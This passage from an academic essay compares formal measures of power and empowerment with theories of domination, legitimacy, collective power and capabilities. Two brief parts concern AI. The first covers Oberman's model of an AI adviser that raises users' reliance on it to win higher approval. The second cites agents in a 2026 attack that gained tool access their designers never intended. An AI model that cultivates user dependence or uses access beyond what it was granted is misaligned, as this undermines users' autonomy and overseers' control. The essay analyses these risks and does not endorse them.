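The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, and that domination is not a separate kind of unfreedom. The figures based on A's behaviour fit this view, since they fall gradually as A locks the doors more often.

Carter and Kramer can also explain part of what seems wrong with the slave's life. Suppose A leaves the doors open only if B flatters A each morning. B can still reach all four rooms, but can no longer skip the flattery and go to Room 3. If A had no keys, B could choose among eight combinations of a room with flattery or silence, which is 3 bits. Because A has the keys, B has only five, or about 2.32 bits. An ordinary measure therefore reflects this loss of options, provided the modeller records whether B flatters A.

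It doesn't help with an A who wants nothing from B. Kramer accepts this. He imagines a gentle giant who could rule his neighbours but hates the idea and goes off to live alone, and he thinks the neighbours remain free.

Republicans reply that we can make interference unlikely by trying to improve the master's character, or by reducing his power or other people's dependence on him. Lovett and Sean Ingham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, favour the second approach. For B, this means taking away A's keys or building another way into the rooms.

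Carter and Kramer could often support the same policies as republicans, because we rarely know that someone who could interfere never will. But they disagree about cases where we do know. If A will certainly never lock a door, Carter and Kramer think B has lost nothing, while republicans think B is still at A's mercy. The choice between the two kinds of formula depends on who is right about this, so we can't use the formulas to settle the disagreement.

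### Powers with checks on them

The worst case includes everything A could do, however much A would regret it. A heavy legal fine for locking B out of Room 3 may stop A from ever doing it, but B's guaranteed value for that goal is still 0. If a court instead sends someone to unlock the door by noon, B is sure of half a day in Room 3, so the guaranteed value is 0.5.

Pettit would count both as checks, since he relies on the criminal law to protect people from one another, and it works largely by punishing people after they offend. We could account for the fine by leaving out any action for which it would outweigh what A could gain. But then we would need to know what A wants, and we used the worst case so that we wouldn't have to.

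Andrea's arrangement with Bob raises the same problem. Whether she gave him the keys or he stole them, she can't be sure of a drink tonight. The difference appears only if the model covers several days and includes her right to ask for the keys back. She can then secure a drink on six of the next seven evenings if Bob has to comply, but on none of them if he can ignore her.

A worst-case formula also gives the same result for a thief who steals A's keys for one morning as for A on that morning. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that republicans, including Pettit, are wrong to treat a mugging as a clear case of domination, because they look only at the encounter between two people and neglect the social structure behind it.

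### Could any large enough group interfere?

The people who enforce the checks could also interfere with B if they acted together. Simpson, drawing on work by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, argues that republican freedom is therefore impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one master is ready to attack, the slave depends on the goodwill of the other two. The slave still depends on his masters' goodwill when all three are kind, although two of them would then have to turn against him to put him in danger.

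Simpson also describes a Dalit (a member of a caste once called Untouchable) drawing water from a well that higher castes use. He could fight off one attacker but not two. Suppose everyone in the village has come to reject the caste system, and he no longer thinks about the danger. Only the villagers' convictions protect him, and Pettit holds that convictions aren't enough. Kings and generals are in the same position, since enough people could always unite against them.

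Republicans could reply that a group that hasn't formed has no will, so nobody can be subject to it. Kolodny suggests a test they could use, though he doesn't endorse it. The test is whether one person who decided to interfere would succeed if everyone else's intentions stayed the same.

We can apply this test to the four rooms. Suppose A, C and D each have a key, and the three doors lock only if at least two of these people turn their keys. The table shows the lowest channel-capacity empowerment that each person or group could leave B with if everyone else acts as they already intend.

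| Who might do anything | A intends to turn the key, C and D don't | Nobody intends to |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| C alone | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| D alone | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Any two together | 0 bits | 0 bits |

By Kolodny's test, B is free from domination when all three are kind. But Pettit relies on ordinary citizens to keep the government in check by being ready to resist it together. Simpson argues that if citizens have this power as a group, they also have the power to dominate any individual, and if they don't have it, the government dominates everyone.

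Lovett and Ingham's answer to Carter and Kramer suggests a more modest reply to Simpson. If the aim is to reduce people's power and others' dependence on them, republicans don't have to eliminate every possible conspiracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that republican freedom comes in degrees. One way to measure the degree is to count how many people would have to act together to break B's guarantee. The number is one if A has the only keys, two in the last column of the table, and perhaps thousands in a country with honest courts.

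This reply gives up the claim that institutions can make someone completely free, and it does not specify how much protection is enough. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen thinks that republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to say for certain.

### An adviser who can only talk

Oberman's model of advice, from August 2026, is the fullest formal version of the republican idea. It replaces A's keys with influence. An adviser, such as an AI system, sends a person messages and can do nothing else. The person follows the advice in a share ε of cases and otherwise acts independently:

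next state ~ (1 − ε) T₀ + ε D

Here T₀ gives the probabilities of each next state when the person acts as they would have anyway, and D gives them when the person does what the message says. Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions and a year later follows every turn without thinking. Reliance therefore changes over time:

next ε = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε)

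The number η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 for every message and δ is 0, ε rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 over the first three messages, and reaches about 0.79 after 15. With the same η and a δ of 0.05, ε levels off at two-thirds.

An adviser may have a reason to build users' reliance on it even if it has no interest in controlling anyone. Oberman assumes that users who rely on an adviser rate its answers more highly, but that messages designed to build reliance are slightly less useful and get lower ratings at first. In one of his examples, an adviser that values each round's approval at 0.45 times the previous round's never builds reliance. With a factor of 0.55, it does so twice and then stops, and with a factor of 0.99, it continues until ε is about 0.99.

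The person's power is what they can guarantee for each possible goal u:

W_u(x, ε) = max over π of [ min over σ of V_u(x, ε) ]

Here x is the current state, π is the person's plan, σ is the adviser's way of choosing messages, and V_u is the total discounted value to the person. The calculation holds ε fixed. Oberman takes the minimum over all possible messages because he wants to measure power against another party's arbitrary will, as Pettit does.

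His main result about this measure is that more influence never raises the guarantee, whatever the person's goal. For example, an adviser that the person follows 50% of the time can exactly copy the effect of one they follow 20% of the time. It can send the weaker adviser's messages 40% of the time, which determines 20% of what the person does, and otherwise tell the person to do what they were going to do anyway. The worst it can do to the person is therefore at least as bad as the worst the weaker adviser can do.

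The proof needs what Oberman calls the Echo assumption, that whatever the person could do alone, some message or mixture of messages can reproduce it. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that can write almost any text. It fails for a navigation device that can only give the fastest route. Following such a device more often could raise the guarantee, because it cannot give bad directions.

The proof also assumes that people who don't follow the advice ignore it entirely. A real driver might infer from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that people who can use advice this way have at least as large a guarantee, but he leaves open whether their guarantee always falls as influence grows.

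### The kindly adviser

In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always choose the hard task. The adviser could tell them to do the easy one, so their guarantee is 1 − ε per round. If the adviser is benevolent and always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 in every round, but when ε is 0.3, their guarantee is still only 0.7. Oberman comments that "the person could not resist if it stopped".

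The adviser closely resembles the kindly master, and the guarantee captures what republicans object to. But Oberman also defines an index of disempowerment, which compares what the person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect given the adviser's actual behaviour. This index is 0 for the benevolent adviser. Carter and Kramer could accept the index, while Pettit could accept the guarantee.

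Unlike a slave, who can't dismiss his master, most people can stop taking advice. Oberman's model doesn't include this option, since the person has no action that lowers ε and reliance fades only at the fixed rate δ. This may be realistic for a driver who has forgotten how to find the way. But for someone who could easily change advisers, the guarantee exaggerates the loss because it leaves out the person's control over the arrangement.

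### Matching the model to theories of power

Oberman says that social science's main accounts of power "map directly onto the model". He is most convincing about Dahl. T₀ is the baseline in Dahl's phrase "would not otherwise do", and ε limits how far the adviser can move the person away from it. But Dahl's formula measures the effect of a particular act, while Oberman measures the largest effect the adviser could have. For the benevolent adviser in the simple example, Dahl's measure is 0 and Oberman's is ε.

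Oberman matches Bachrach and Baratz's control of the agenda to the fall in the person's guarantee. This match is less convincing, because keeping an issue off the agenda would change the person's options. The model holds those options fixed, and the guarantee falls only because the person follows advice. In the simple example, the guarantee is 1 − ε, so the quantities Oberman matches to the first and second faces of power are equal.

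He doesn't claim to model Lukes's third dimension. He matches Pettit's domination to a high ε. The worst-case calculation does reflect Pettit's view that goodwill isn't enough, but ε measures only how much influence the adviser has, not whether anyone controls that influence. For example, a patient who can sue a doctor and one who can't might follow medical advice equally often.

Sen understands welfare as the set of lives a person can actually choose. Oberman calls this the "normative twin" of the set of futures a person can bring about. Both concern what someone could do rather than what they do. But Sen also asks which of those lives people have reason to value, while the set of futures includes no such judgement.

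### Domination in AI ethics

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines domination as part of a formal model of how AI systems can benefit or wrong people. One party dominates another if it has enough power over the other's information or circumstances to get the other to do what it wants, regardless of the other's own values. The paper's example is someone who controls which information a social media platform shows people and uses that control to win support for a political movement.

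Taken literally, this definition covers the kindly master, because his slave would obey if he gave an order. But London and Heidari decide whether an interaction is permissible by comparing the lives open to a person before and after it, so they have no interaction to assess if the master does nothing.

London and Heidari also give good intentions more weight than Pettit does. If you are about to board the wrong train and a friend pulls you back because there is no time to explain, they count this as assistance, provided the friend knows what you want and does you no greater harm. For Pettit, someone's power over you isn't acceptable just because they know and care about what you want. London and Heidari's approach would therefore favour the benevolent adviser, while Pettit would still ask who could stop the adviser.

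Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies Pettit's view to the algorithms that choose posts and advertisements online. He argues that these algorithms and the companies behind them can influence people's thoughts and behaviour "with impunity and at will". For example, a study that Facebook helped with found that people posted more positive or negative messages depending on what Facebook showed them. As an example of political domination, Hamilton describes how X hid some posts before a Turkish election at the request of the country's leaders. The Turkish public had no way to hold the company to account.

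Some of his examples are weaker. He compares a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that advertisements won't spoil the surprise, to a slave who flatters his master. But the man can protect himself with a couple of clicks.

One objection is that people can leave these platforms. Hamilton replies that avoiding data collection altogether would mean almost giving up the internet, and that those who leave still live under laws and politicians that other users' votes helped to choose. He agrees with critics that newspapers and television can also dominate people.

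Hamilton acknowledges research suggesting that social media algorithms do less harm than many people feared, but he thinks the potential for influence is enough. Carter and Kramer would disagree. Even for a republican, though, the companies must actually have this power. Evidence that users' beliefs are hard to change would count against their having it, but studies of the algorithms in ordinary use can't show how much a company could influence users if it tried.

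Hamilton welcomes features that give users some control, such as a button for rejecting unwanted posts. By Pettit's standard, such a button does little to check the company's power if the company can remove it whenever it likes. Hamilton puts more weight on political institutions, including international ones, that could hold the companies to account.

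## Can a formal measure tell authority from usurpation, or a group from its members?

Suppose the residents of a building with the four rooms elect A as caretaker and give A the keys to Rooms 2, 3 and 4. In an identical building next door, U steals the keys and takes over as caretaker. A and U lock the doors on the same days, and the residents respond in the same way. A and U each have 0.56 bits of channel-capacity empowerment over where a resident spends the day, and a resident behind locked doors loses 2 bits in either building. Yet most people would say that only A has authority.

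For goal-attainment power, the tie follows from an axiom. Heitzig and Potham require a person's ability to attain a goal to depend only on the probabilities of the possible sequences of states. If the election and the theft lead to the same sequences with the same probabilities, the residents' scores must be the same in both cases.

We could add a label to each state to show whether the caretaker is lawful. This gives eight combinations of room and label, but a resident who can't change the label can reach only four of them in either building, so goal-attainment power is still 2 bits with the doors open, ignoring any discount for delay. Another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, neutrality, rules out giving the four lawful combinations more weight.

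### Accepted and rightful legitimacy

People use "legitimacy" in two senses. Power has accepted legitimacy if the people subject to it believe its holder has a right to it, and rightful legitimacy if the holder does have that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* names Weber as the most influential source of the first, descriptive sense.

Most political philosophers start from rightful authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a state has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them, or an important group such as its officials, think it has a right to rule. Describing this belief therefore requires some idea of rightful authority.

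In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz's own test of rightful authority is whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding for themselves. For example, a resident who wants to avoid rotten floorboards should follow a caretaker who knows where they are. By this test, U might have more authority than A if U knows the building better. Many critics object that knowing best doesn't give anyone a right to command.

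In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), Beetham took a position between Weber and the philosophers. He thought that power is legitimate if people's beliefs justify it, and that believing it is legitimate does not make it so. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* lists his three criteria and the name for failing each. The right-hand column applies them to the caretaker.

| What legitimate power requires | Name for its absence | Example |
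|---|---|---|
| It conforms to the rules | Illegitimacy | A wins the election by stuffing the ballot box |
| Shared beliefs justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | Only the last caretaker's eldest son may stand, and hardly anyone still thinks this fair |
| People express their consent | Delegitimation | The residents stop paying A's wages and refuse to vote |

If nobody finds out about the ballot box, A has accepted legitimacy but fails Beetham's test of conforming to the rules.

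Beetham looks for consent in what people do, such as voting or swearing an oath, as well as in what they think. Consent can change whether an act wrongs someone without changing the act's physical effects. If B asks A to lock the other three rooms so that B will finish some work in Room 1, B loses 2 bits once the doors are locked, just as if A had acted against B's wishes. But B can't complain of being wronged, at least until B asks to be let out. A model that starts before the request can show that B controlled the locks, but not that B gave A permission.

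Accepted legitimacy can still affect a measure by changing what people do. Suppose A has no keys and tells B to go to Room 1. B obeys with probability q and otherwise picks a room at random. The order raises the probability that B is in Room 1 from 1/4 to q + (1 − q)/4, so M, Dahl's measure of power, is 0.75q. If B obeys with probability 0.9 when B thinks A is entitled to give orders and 0.1 otherwise, M is 0.675 in the first case and 0.075 in the second. Heitzig and Potham's measure can reflect social norms similarly, because it uses a model of how people behave. But U can also reach 0.675 by forging the election results, so neither measure reflects rightful legitimacy.

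### Acts that count as other acts

Some powers exist only because other people recognise the rules that create them. A registrar can marry two people by speaking a few words, and a parliament can pass a law by voting. Philosophers call these normative powers, because their holders use them to change people's rights and duties. In *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, Governatori and Rotolo contrast them with practical ability. Almost anyone can raise a hand, but doing so counts as a bid only under the rules of an auction.

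The philosopher John Searle described such rules with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Smit and Buekens (2023) give the example of a president, who holds the office because the country's governing institution recognises them as president, not because of any physical property. If someone without the required status performs a wedding, the couple usually isn't married. Breaking a law against theft is different, because the theft still happens and the thief may go to prison.

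In 1996 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned Searle's formula into a formal logic. Grossi and Jones, in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, explain how it works for a wedding. Let p mean that the registrar pronounces the couple married, and let m mean that they are married. The statement p ⇒c m means that p counts as m in institution c. D_c m means, roughly, that m holds as far as the institution is concerned. Two principles connect these statements:

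(p ⇒c m) → D_c(p → m)

(p ⇒c m) → (p → D_c p)

If the registrar makes the pronouncement, the lower principle gives D_c p, so the institution recognises the pronouncement. The upper principle gives D_c(p → m), so the institution also recognises that the marriage follows from it. Together these give D_c m. If U makes the same speech without a licence, no rule connects it to m, and no marriage follows.

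Jones and Sergot also considered someone who influences a registrar into performing a wedding. The couple are married, but that person hasn't gained the power to marry people. If the person is a blackmailer who always succeeds, they have 1 bit of channel-capacity empowerment over whether the couple marry, the same as a registrar who decides freely. The logic separates the two because only the registrar's act counts as creating a marriage. Jones and Sergot therefore didn't allow extra facts to be added freely to the left-hand side of a rule. Governatori and Rotolo give another reason for caution, since raising a hand may count as a bid even if raising a hand and scratching one's head does not.

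Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, think that "if–then" statements miss part of what constitutive rules do. "Bicycles count as vehicles" only classifies bicycles, whereas raising a hand at an auction creates a bid.

Jones and Sergot's logic can therefore express a difference between A and U that the numerical measures omit. If U seizes a country and writes a new constitution, U's decrees count as law under the new constitution but not under the old one, and the logic can represent both facts by using a different c for each constitution. It doesn't determine which constitution people should obey, and it doesn't measure how much anyone can do.

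The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that words for legal status refer to anything. He thought they were a convenient way to connect facts to their legal consequences. If there are five ways to become the owner of a house and ownership has eight consequences, we would need 40 rules to connect them directly. With the word "owner" in between, we need only 13. On Ross's view, a measure could perhaps leave out authority if it included all the consequences. In his examples the consequences are duties, such as a duty to repay a loan, so the measure would have to include duties. A model that records only whether people pay can't show whether they owed the money.

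### Dismissing the caretaker

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) represents what people can do and what they have authority to do in the same model. In its example, an owner gives goods to a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, the broker's authority to sell ends, but the broker may still have the goods and be able to sell them, which the paper calls an "illegitimate ability". If the broker sells the goods first, the authority to sell them can remain after the broker is no longer able to use it, which the paper calls an "ungrounded power".

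The physical part of Marino and colleagues' model is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for resources and an action is possible only when the tokens it needs are in place. The institutional part lists each person's current powers and duties. Each action can change the list, but the list never prevents an action. The researchers use this to prove that changing the rules about who has authority does not change what anyone is able to do. Removing an illegitimate ability therefore requires changing the physical part of the system.

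If the residents vote to dismiss A but A has copied the keys, A still has 0.56 bits until somebody changes the locks. Marino and colleagues have a similar concern about AI agents. They cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case where agents permitted to use certain tools gained access that the system's designers never intended.

The proof suits keys and passwords better than orders. When a president dismisses a minister, the minister's staff usually stop obeying, so the minister loses the ability along with the authority. The model also doesn't determine whether an unauthorised act has its intended legal effect. In the example, a sale by the bankrupt broker still cancels the broker's duty to sell. Jones and Sergot's logic, by contrast, lets us treat an unauthorised act as void.

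### What, how and who

A company that runs a search engine can have great power over what people learn without breaking any law. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, asks when such power is justified. The title refers to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what options they have. Lazar thinks this power raises objections even when its results are good, because it can threaten individual freedom, social equality and a community's ability to govern itself. To answer these objections fully, it has to meet three standards:

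- *What:* people must use the power for justified ends.
- *How:* they must follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and letting people contest decisions and remove those who repeatedly abuse their position.
- *Who:* the people who exercise the power must have the authority to do so. The more an institution affects people's lives, the more important it is that this authority comes from them.

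Lazar illustrates the last standard with the phone apps that warned people about exposure to COVID-19. To work well on most phones, the apps had to use a system that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy by keeping contacts out of a central database, so it couldn't support the manual tracing that health officials were doing. Lazar argues that democratic health authorities should have made this decision, whether or not the companies struck the right balance between privacy and public health.

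If a health authority had chosen the same system, users would have had the same options and every formal measure would have given the same results. The example therefore isolates the question of who decides. Lazar relies mainly on the intuition that the companies lacked the authority to make this choice. Someone who thinks companies may design their products as they please could reject that intuition, although few other products affected so many people's health.

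### Should a measure leave legitimacy out?

We could treat legitimacy separately and use the formulas only to measure what people can do. People who disagree about whether A won the election fairly could still agree that A has 0.56 bits. If we gave U a lower score because U stole the keys, we would understate how much U can do. This would be a serious fault in a measure meant to detect when an AI system is amassing power, because the system might have no right to that power.

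These are good reasons for leaving out rightful legitimacy, but they don't apply as well to accepted legitimacy or legal powers. To predict whether B will obey A, we need to know whether B thinks A is entitled to give orders. A researcher also doesn't have to approve of the marriage laws to report that a registrar has the power to marry people.

The essay *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) challenges the separation itself, arguing that a social scientist's description of a political situation can yield a judgement of its rightful legitimacy without any moral assumptions. It proposes examining people's beliefs on epistemic grounds, by asking whether they have good reason to hold them. For example, if the residents support U only because U controls the building's newsletter, their support is poor evidence that U should be in charge. But we also have to assume that a ruler's legitimacy depends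 on what the residents would believe if they were better informed, which Raz would not accept.

Leaving legitimacy out matters more when an AI system uses the measure as its goal. If the residents' prospects are the same under A and U, a system that maximises their goal-attainment power has no basis for favouring the elected caretaker. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, which is one reason they don't want a system to maximise it fully. The system's designers could add a separate rule against helping usurpers, but they would then have to decide who counts as a usurper.

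### Power that belongs to a group

The residents elected A together, and none of them could have done it alone. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt defined all power this way, as people's ability to act together. She thought that power belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does, and that someone "in power" is acting on behalf of the people who support them. In her view, a ruler who loses this support can still use violence, but violence can only destroy power, not create it.

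In a 1963 essay, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons compared power to money. He defined power as a society's general capacity to get its members to meet binding obligations in pursuit of collective goals. He argued that a government can create more power by winning people's confidence, much as a bank creates credit, so one person's gain in power need not be another's loss. Parsons also included legitimacy in the definition, so he would not have called U's use of the stolen keys power in the full sense.

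Lukes objected that definitions like Arendt's and Parsons's hide the conflicts in which some people have power over others. We can use a small committee as an example to see how far each side is right.

### Three voters

Suppose three people vote on a proposal by majority, and two of them decide by tossing coins. As before, the remaining voter can raise the probability that the proposal passes from 1/4 to 3/4 by voting yes instead of no. The voter's channel-capacity empowerment over the result is

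1 + ¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.19 bits

| Who is choosing | Channel-capacity empowerment over the result |
|---|---|
| One voter, if the other two toss coins | 0.19 bits |
| Three voters, each scored this way and added up | 0.57 bits |
| Any two who agree how to vote | 1 bit |
| All three together | 1 bit |
| One voter, if the other two always agree | 0 bits |

The sum of the individual scores is too low because each calculation treats the other two voters as noise, whereas two voters who agree on a plan can get either result for certain. The gap remains in larger committees. With 101 members, each has about 0.0046 bits, which adds up to about 0.46, but any 51 who coordinate have 1 bit between them.

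An agreement between two voters raises their combined power from 0.38 bits to 1 bit, as Arendt and Parsons would expect. It also reduces the third voter's power from 0.19 bits to 0, the kind of loss that concerned Lukes.

Two voters who have never met could also settle the result if they happened to coordinate. Lazar distinguishes a group, which has internal structure such as rules for membership or making decisions, from an aggregate, which is just a set of people. Meta is a group, while Facebook's users are an aggregate. We need to include this structure in the model to know whether the two voters really have 1 bit.

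If Voter 2 follows Voter 1's lead half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, Voter 1 has about 0.46 bits of power. If Voter 2 always follows, Voter 1 has 1 bit, but this falls back to 0.19 bits as soon as Voter 2 stops following. The formula assigns Voter 1 power that Arendt would say belongs to both voters.

Power over a group can also be much greater than power over any one of its members. Lazar imagines someone who can slightly influence every voter in an evenly divided country. If a million and one people vote by tossing coins, each side wins half the time. Suppose someone raises each voter's probability of choosing one side from 50% to 50.1%. By Dahl's measure, this person's power over each voter is only 0.001, but their power over the result is about 0.48, because that side now wins about 97.7% of the time.

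### Voting indices and coalition logic

Political scientists and lawyers have their own formulas for power in votes. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a voter is decisive when every combination of the other members' votes is equally likely. It gives each voter in the committee of three 1/2. The Shapley-Shubik index averages over the orders in which members could vote, and gives each voter 1/3.

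The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices can also give the same voters different shares of power. In Riker's example, three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes. Their Shapley-Shubik shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They are decisive with probabilities 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so their Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used his index in 1965 to criticise the county board of Nassau County, New York. The board's six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes and needed 58 to pass a measure. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass anything, and the other three could never change a result, so the member with 21 votes had no more power than those with 2.

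Both indices start from what every possible coalition can achieve, but then score individual voters. If the two largest members of the board formed a permanent alliance, the third-largest would lose all influence, yet the indices would stay the same unless we changed their assumptions about which coalitions form.

In 2002 the logician Marc Pauly published coalition logic, which describes the power of groups directly. The statement [C]φ means that the members of group C have a joint plan that ensures φ whatever everyone else does. In the committee of three, [{1}]pass is false, because Voters 2 and 3 could both vote no, but [{1, 2}]pass is true. One of Pauly's principles concerns two groups with no members in common:

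([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ)

If one group can ensure φ and the other can ensure ψ, together they can ensure both. The reverse doesn't hold, since Voters 1 and 2 can pass the proposal together even though neither can pass it alone.

Coalition logic uses the same worst case as guaranteed value, but for a group, so it doesn't measure how likely a single voter is to succeed. It also assumes that any set of people can carry out a joint plan, whether they are strangers or old allies.

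### Scoring groups directly

Heitzig and Potham calculate a population's power from its members' individual scores, giving more weight to people with less power. Two populations with the same individual scores therefore get the same total, even if people in only one of them can organise.

Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that we could instead define collective power for every group, using the goals its members might pursue together and their chances of attaining them, and calculate the population's power from all of these scores. If "pass" and "fail" are the only goals and the exponent ζ is 2, which they think is a natural choice, a single voter in the committee has log₂(2 × (3/4)²), or about 0.17 bits. Two voters who can agree on a plan have 1 bit.

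This would reflect organisation if the model specified how well each group could coordinate. But three people can form 7 groups, counting each person alone, and 30 people can form more than a billion, so we would usually have to choose which groups to include. We would also have to handle overlapping groups. Each of the three pairs of voters has 1 bit of power over a vote with two possible results, but these don't add up to 3 bits, because the pairs share members and can't all carry out different plans at once.

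## Are a person's real freedoms the same as the number of outcomes they can reach?

Goal-attainment power is roughly a count of the goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham took inspiration for it from Amartya Sen's "capability approach" to welfare, in which we judge how well off people are by what they could do and be, rather than by what they own. But Sen also asked whether those things were worth doing, which a count of outcomes doesn't measure.

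### What a bicycle is good for

Sen proposed the approach in a lecture in 1979 and later explained it with the example of a bicycle. A bicycle is a resource that provides transport, but someone with paralysed legs can't ride it. Others may be able to ride but live where the roads are impassable, or be women living where custom forbids them to cycle. Sen's followers call physical condition, roads and customs conversion factors, because they affect how well people can turn resources into functionings. Functionings are Sen's term for what a person does or is, such as getting to work or being well fed. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, and a person's capability set contains every combination of functionings they could choose.

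Two people can have the same functionings but different capability sets. Someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but could eat. If eating and not eating are the only outcomes, the fasting person has 1 bit of channel-capacity empowerment and the starving person has 0. The formal measures therefore distinguish the two cases, as Sen does.

London and Heidari adapted Sen's notation for their model:

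b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the person's resources, c is their personal characteristics, s is the condition of their society, and f is one way of using the resources. The result, b, is a list of functionings. The person's freedom, Q, is the set of every b they could get by choosing among the resources and uses open to them. They can't choose c or s at the time, but may be able to change both over the years, for example by learning to read or campaigning for a library. Sen's notation had no separate term for society, so London and Heidari added s.

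Suppose all four doors are open, but Rooms 3 and 4 are upstairs and B uses a wheelchair. B can reach two rooms, and a Markov decision process that includes the stairs gives an option count of 2. A lift or surgery that let B walk would each raise the count to 4, so the count doesn't distinguish between them. London and Heidari treat the choice between changing the person and changing the building as an ethical question.

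### Tying freedom to a life plan

London and Heidari distinguish among functionings. First, they require that people's actions leave everyone with at least one way of living that meets a minimum standard for each basic capability, such as health or contact with other people. This requirement is weak, because it would allow someone's acceptable ways to live to fall from a thousand to one.

Their second requirement protects the person's own life plan. They assume that people have several goals in life and may be unable to put them all on one scale. An option belongs to the person's best available lives if no other option is at least as good for every goal and better for one. Suppose B cares about work and friendship, and the rooms serve these goals as follows:

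| Room | Value for B's work | Value for B's friendships |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Rooms 1, 2 and 3 are among B's best options because each offers a different compromise between work and friendship. Room 4 is not, because Room 1 is better for both. If A closes Room 4, B's channel-capacity empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.58, but London and Heidari's second requirement allows the closure. If A closes Room 3 instead, empowerment falls by the same amount, but the requirement forbids the closure because no other room is as good for B's friendships. If A closes Room 3 and opens a new room worth 2 for work and 4 for friendship, B still has four options, but London and Heidari would say that A has helped.

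London and Heidari use the same idea to separate trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker lets people play music without picking up a phone. This adds to what they can do, but for many users it does nothing for the plans they care about, so London and Heidari call it a weak benefit. An option count would not reflect this difference, because a new gadget and a new cure would each add one option.

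This answers Oberman's objection that channel-capacity empowerment leaves out what a person values. It also makes the result depend on B's values, which London and Heidari hold fixed and assume to be well informed. If B's preferences have adapted so that B no longer hopes for friends, closing Room 3 may meet the second requirement, and only the minimum standards would protect B.

### Three axioms and a count

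Economists had faced the problem of measuring freedom well before AI researchers took up empowerment. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus of options by how much freedom each gives the person choosing. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
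- A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they allow only one ranking of menus, by the number of options. A menu of only Room 1 and a menu of only Room 2 are equal by the first axiom, and if we add Room 3 to both, they stay equal by the third. Repeating this with other rooms makes every pair of rooms equal, then every set of three. The second axiom ranks two rooms above one, and adding a room to both menus puts three above two.

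In a world without chance, channel-capacity empowerment is the logarithm of the number of options, so it ranks situations the same way as counting them. Klyubin and colleagues developed it from information theory 15 years later.

Pattanaik and Xu were unhappy with their result because they thought the third axiom went wrong when options were similar. A menu with only a blue car and a menu with only a train tie, because neither offers a choice. The axiom requires them to remain tied if we add a red car to both, but a choice between a red car and a train seems to offer more than a choice between two colours of car.

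Sen objected that if we just count options, three terrible ones give as much freedom as three excellent ones. He rejected even the first axiom, because being forced to do what you would have chosen anyway takes away less freedom than being forced to do something you hate. A defender of counting can reply that Sen has confused how free people are with how well off they are. Sen answered that we value freedom partly because it lets us live as we have reason to want, so we can't measure it without asking what the options are worth.

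### What someone might want

An alternative to counting options is to value a menu by its best option, according to the person's preferences. The options the person doesn't choose then add nothing to the menu's value. If B wants Room 1, A could lock the other three rooms without reducing B's freedom by this measure. *Freedom, Opportunity, and Well-Being* (Foster, 2011) compares this method with counting and with a third method that uses several possible preferences instead of one.

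David Kreps, an American economist, had supplied the basis for the third method in 1979. He studied people who choose a menu now and an option from it later, when they know more about what they want. Such a person has a reason to keep options open. In 1995 Kenneth Arrow suggested using this idea to measure freedom:

V(M) = E over possible preferences u [ max over x in M of u(x) ]

M is the menu and u(x) is the value of option x under preference u. Suppose Room 1 is now a study, Room 2 a music room, Room 3 a bedroom and Room 4 a flooded cellar. Tomorrow B is equally likely to want to work, play music or sleep. For these purposes, in that order, the study is worth 10, 2 and 1; the music room 3, 10 and 2; the bedroom 2, 4 and 10; and the cellar 0 for all three.

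| Open rooms | Number of options | Best option if B wants to work | Arrow's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 10 | 4.33 |
| Study and cellar | 2 | 10 | 4.33 |
| Study and music room | 2 | 10 | 7.33 |
| Study, music room and bedroom | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Arrow's average avoids the faults of two other measures. Counting outcomes includes the cellar in B's freedom, and considering only B's wish to work excludes everything but the study.

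POWER has the same form as Arrow's formula, with possible goals in place of preferences. When B can go to any open room every day, the factors for time cancel and POWER reduces to Arrow's formula. Turner and colleagues mainly add a world in which today's choice affects tomorrow's options.

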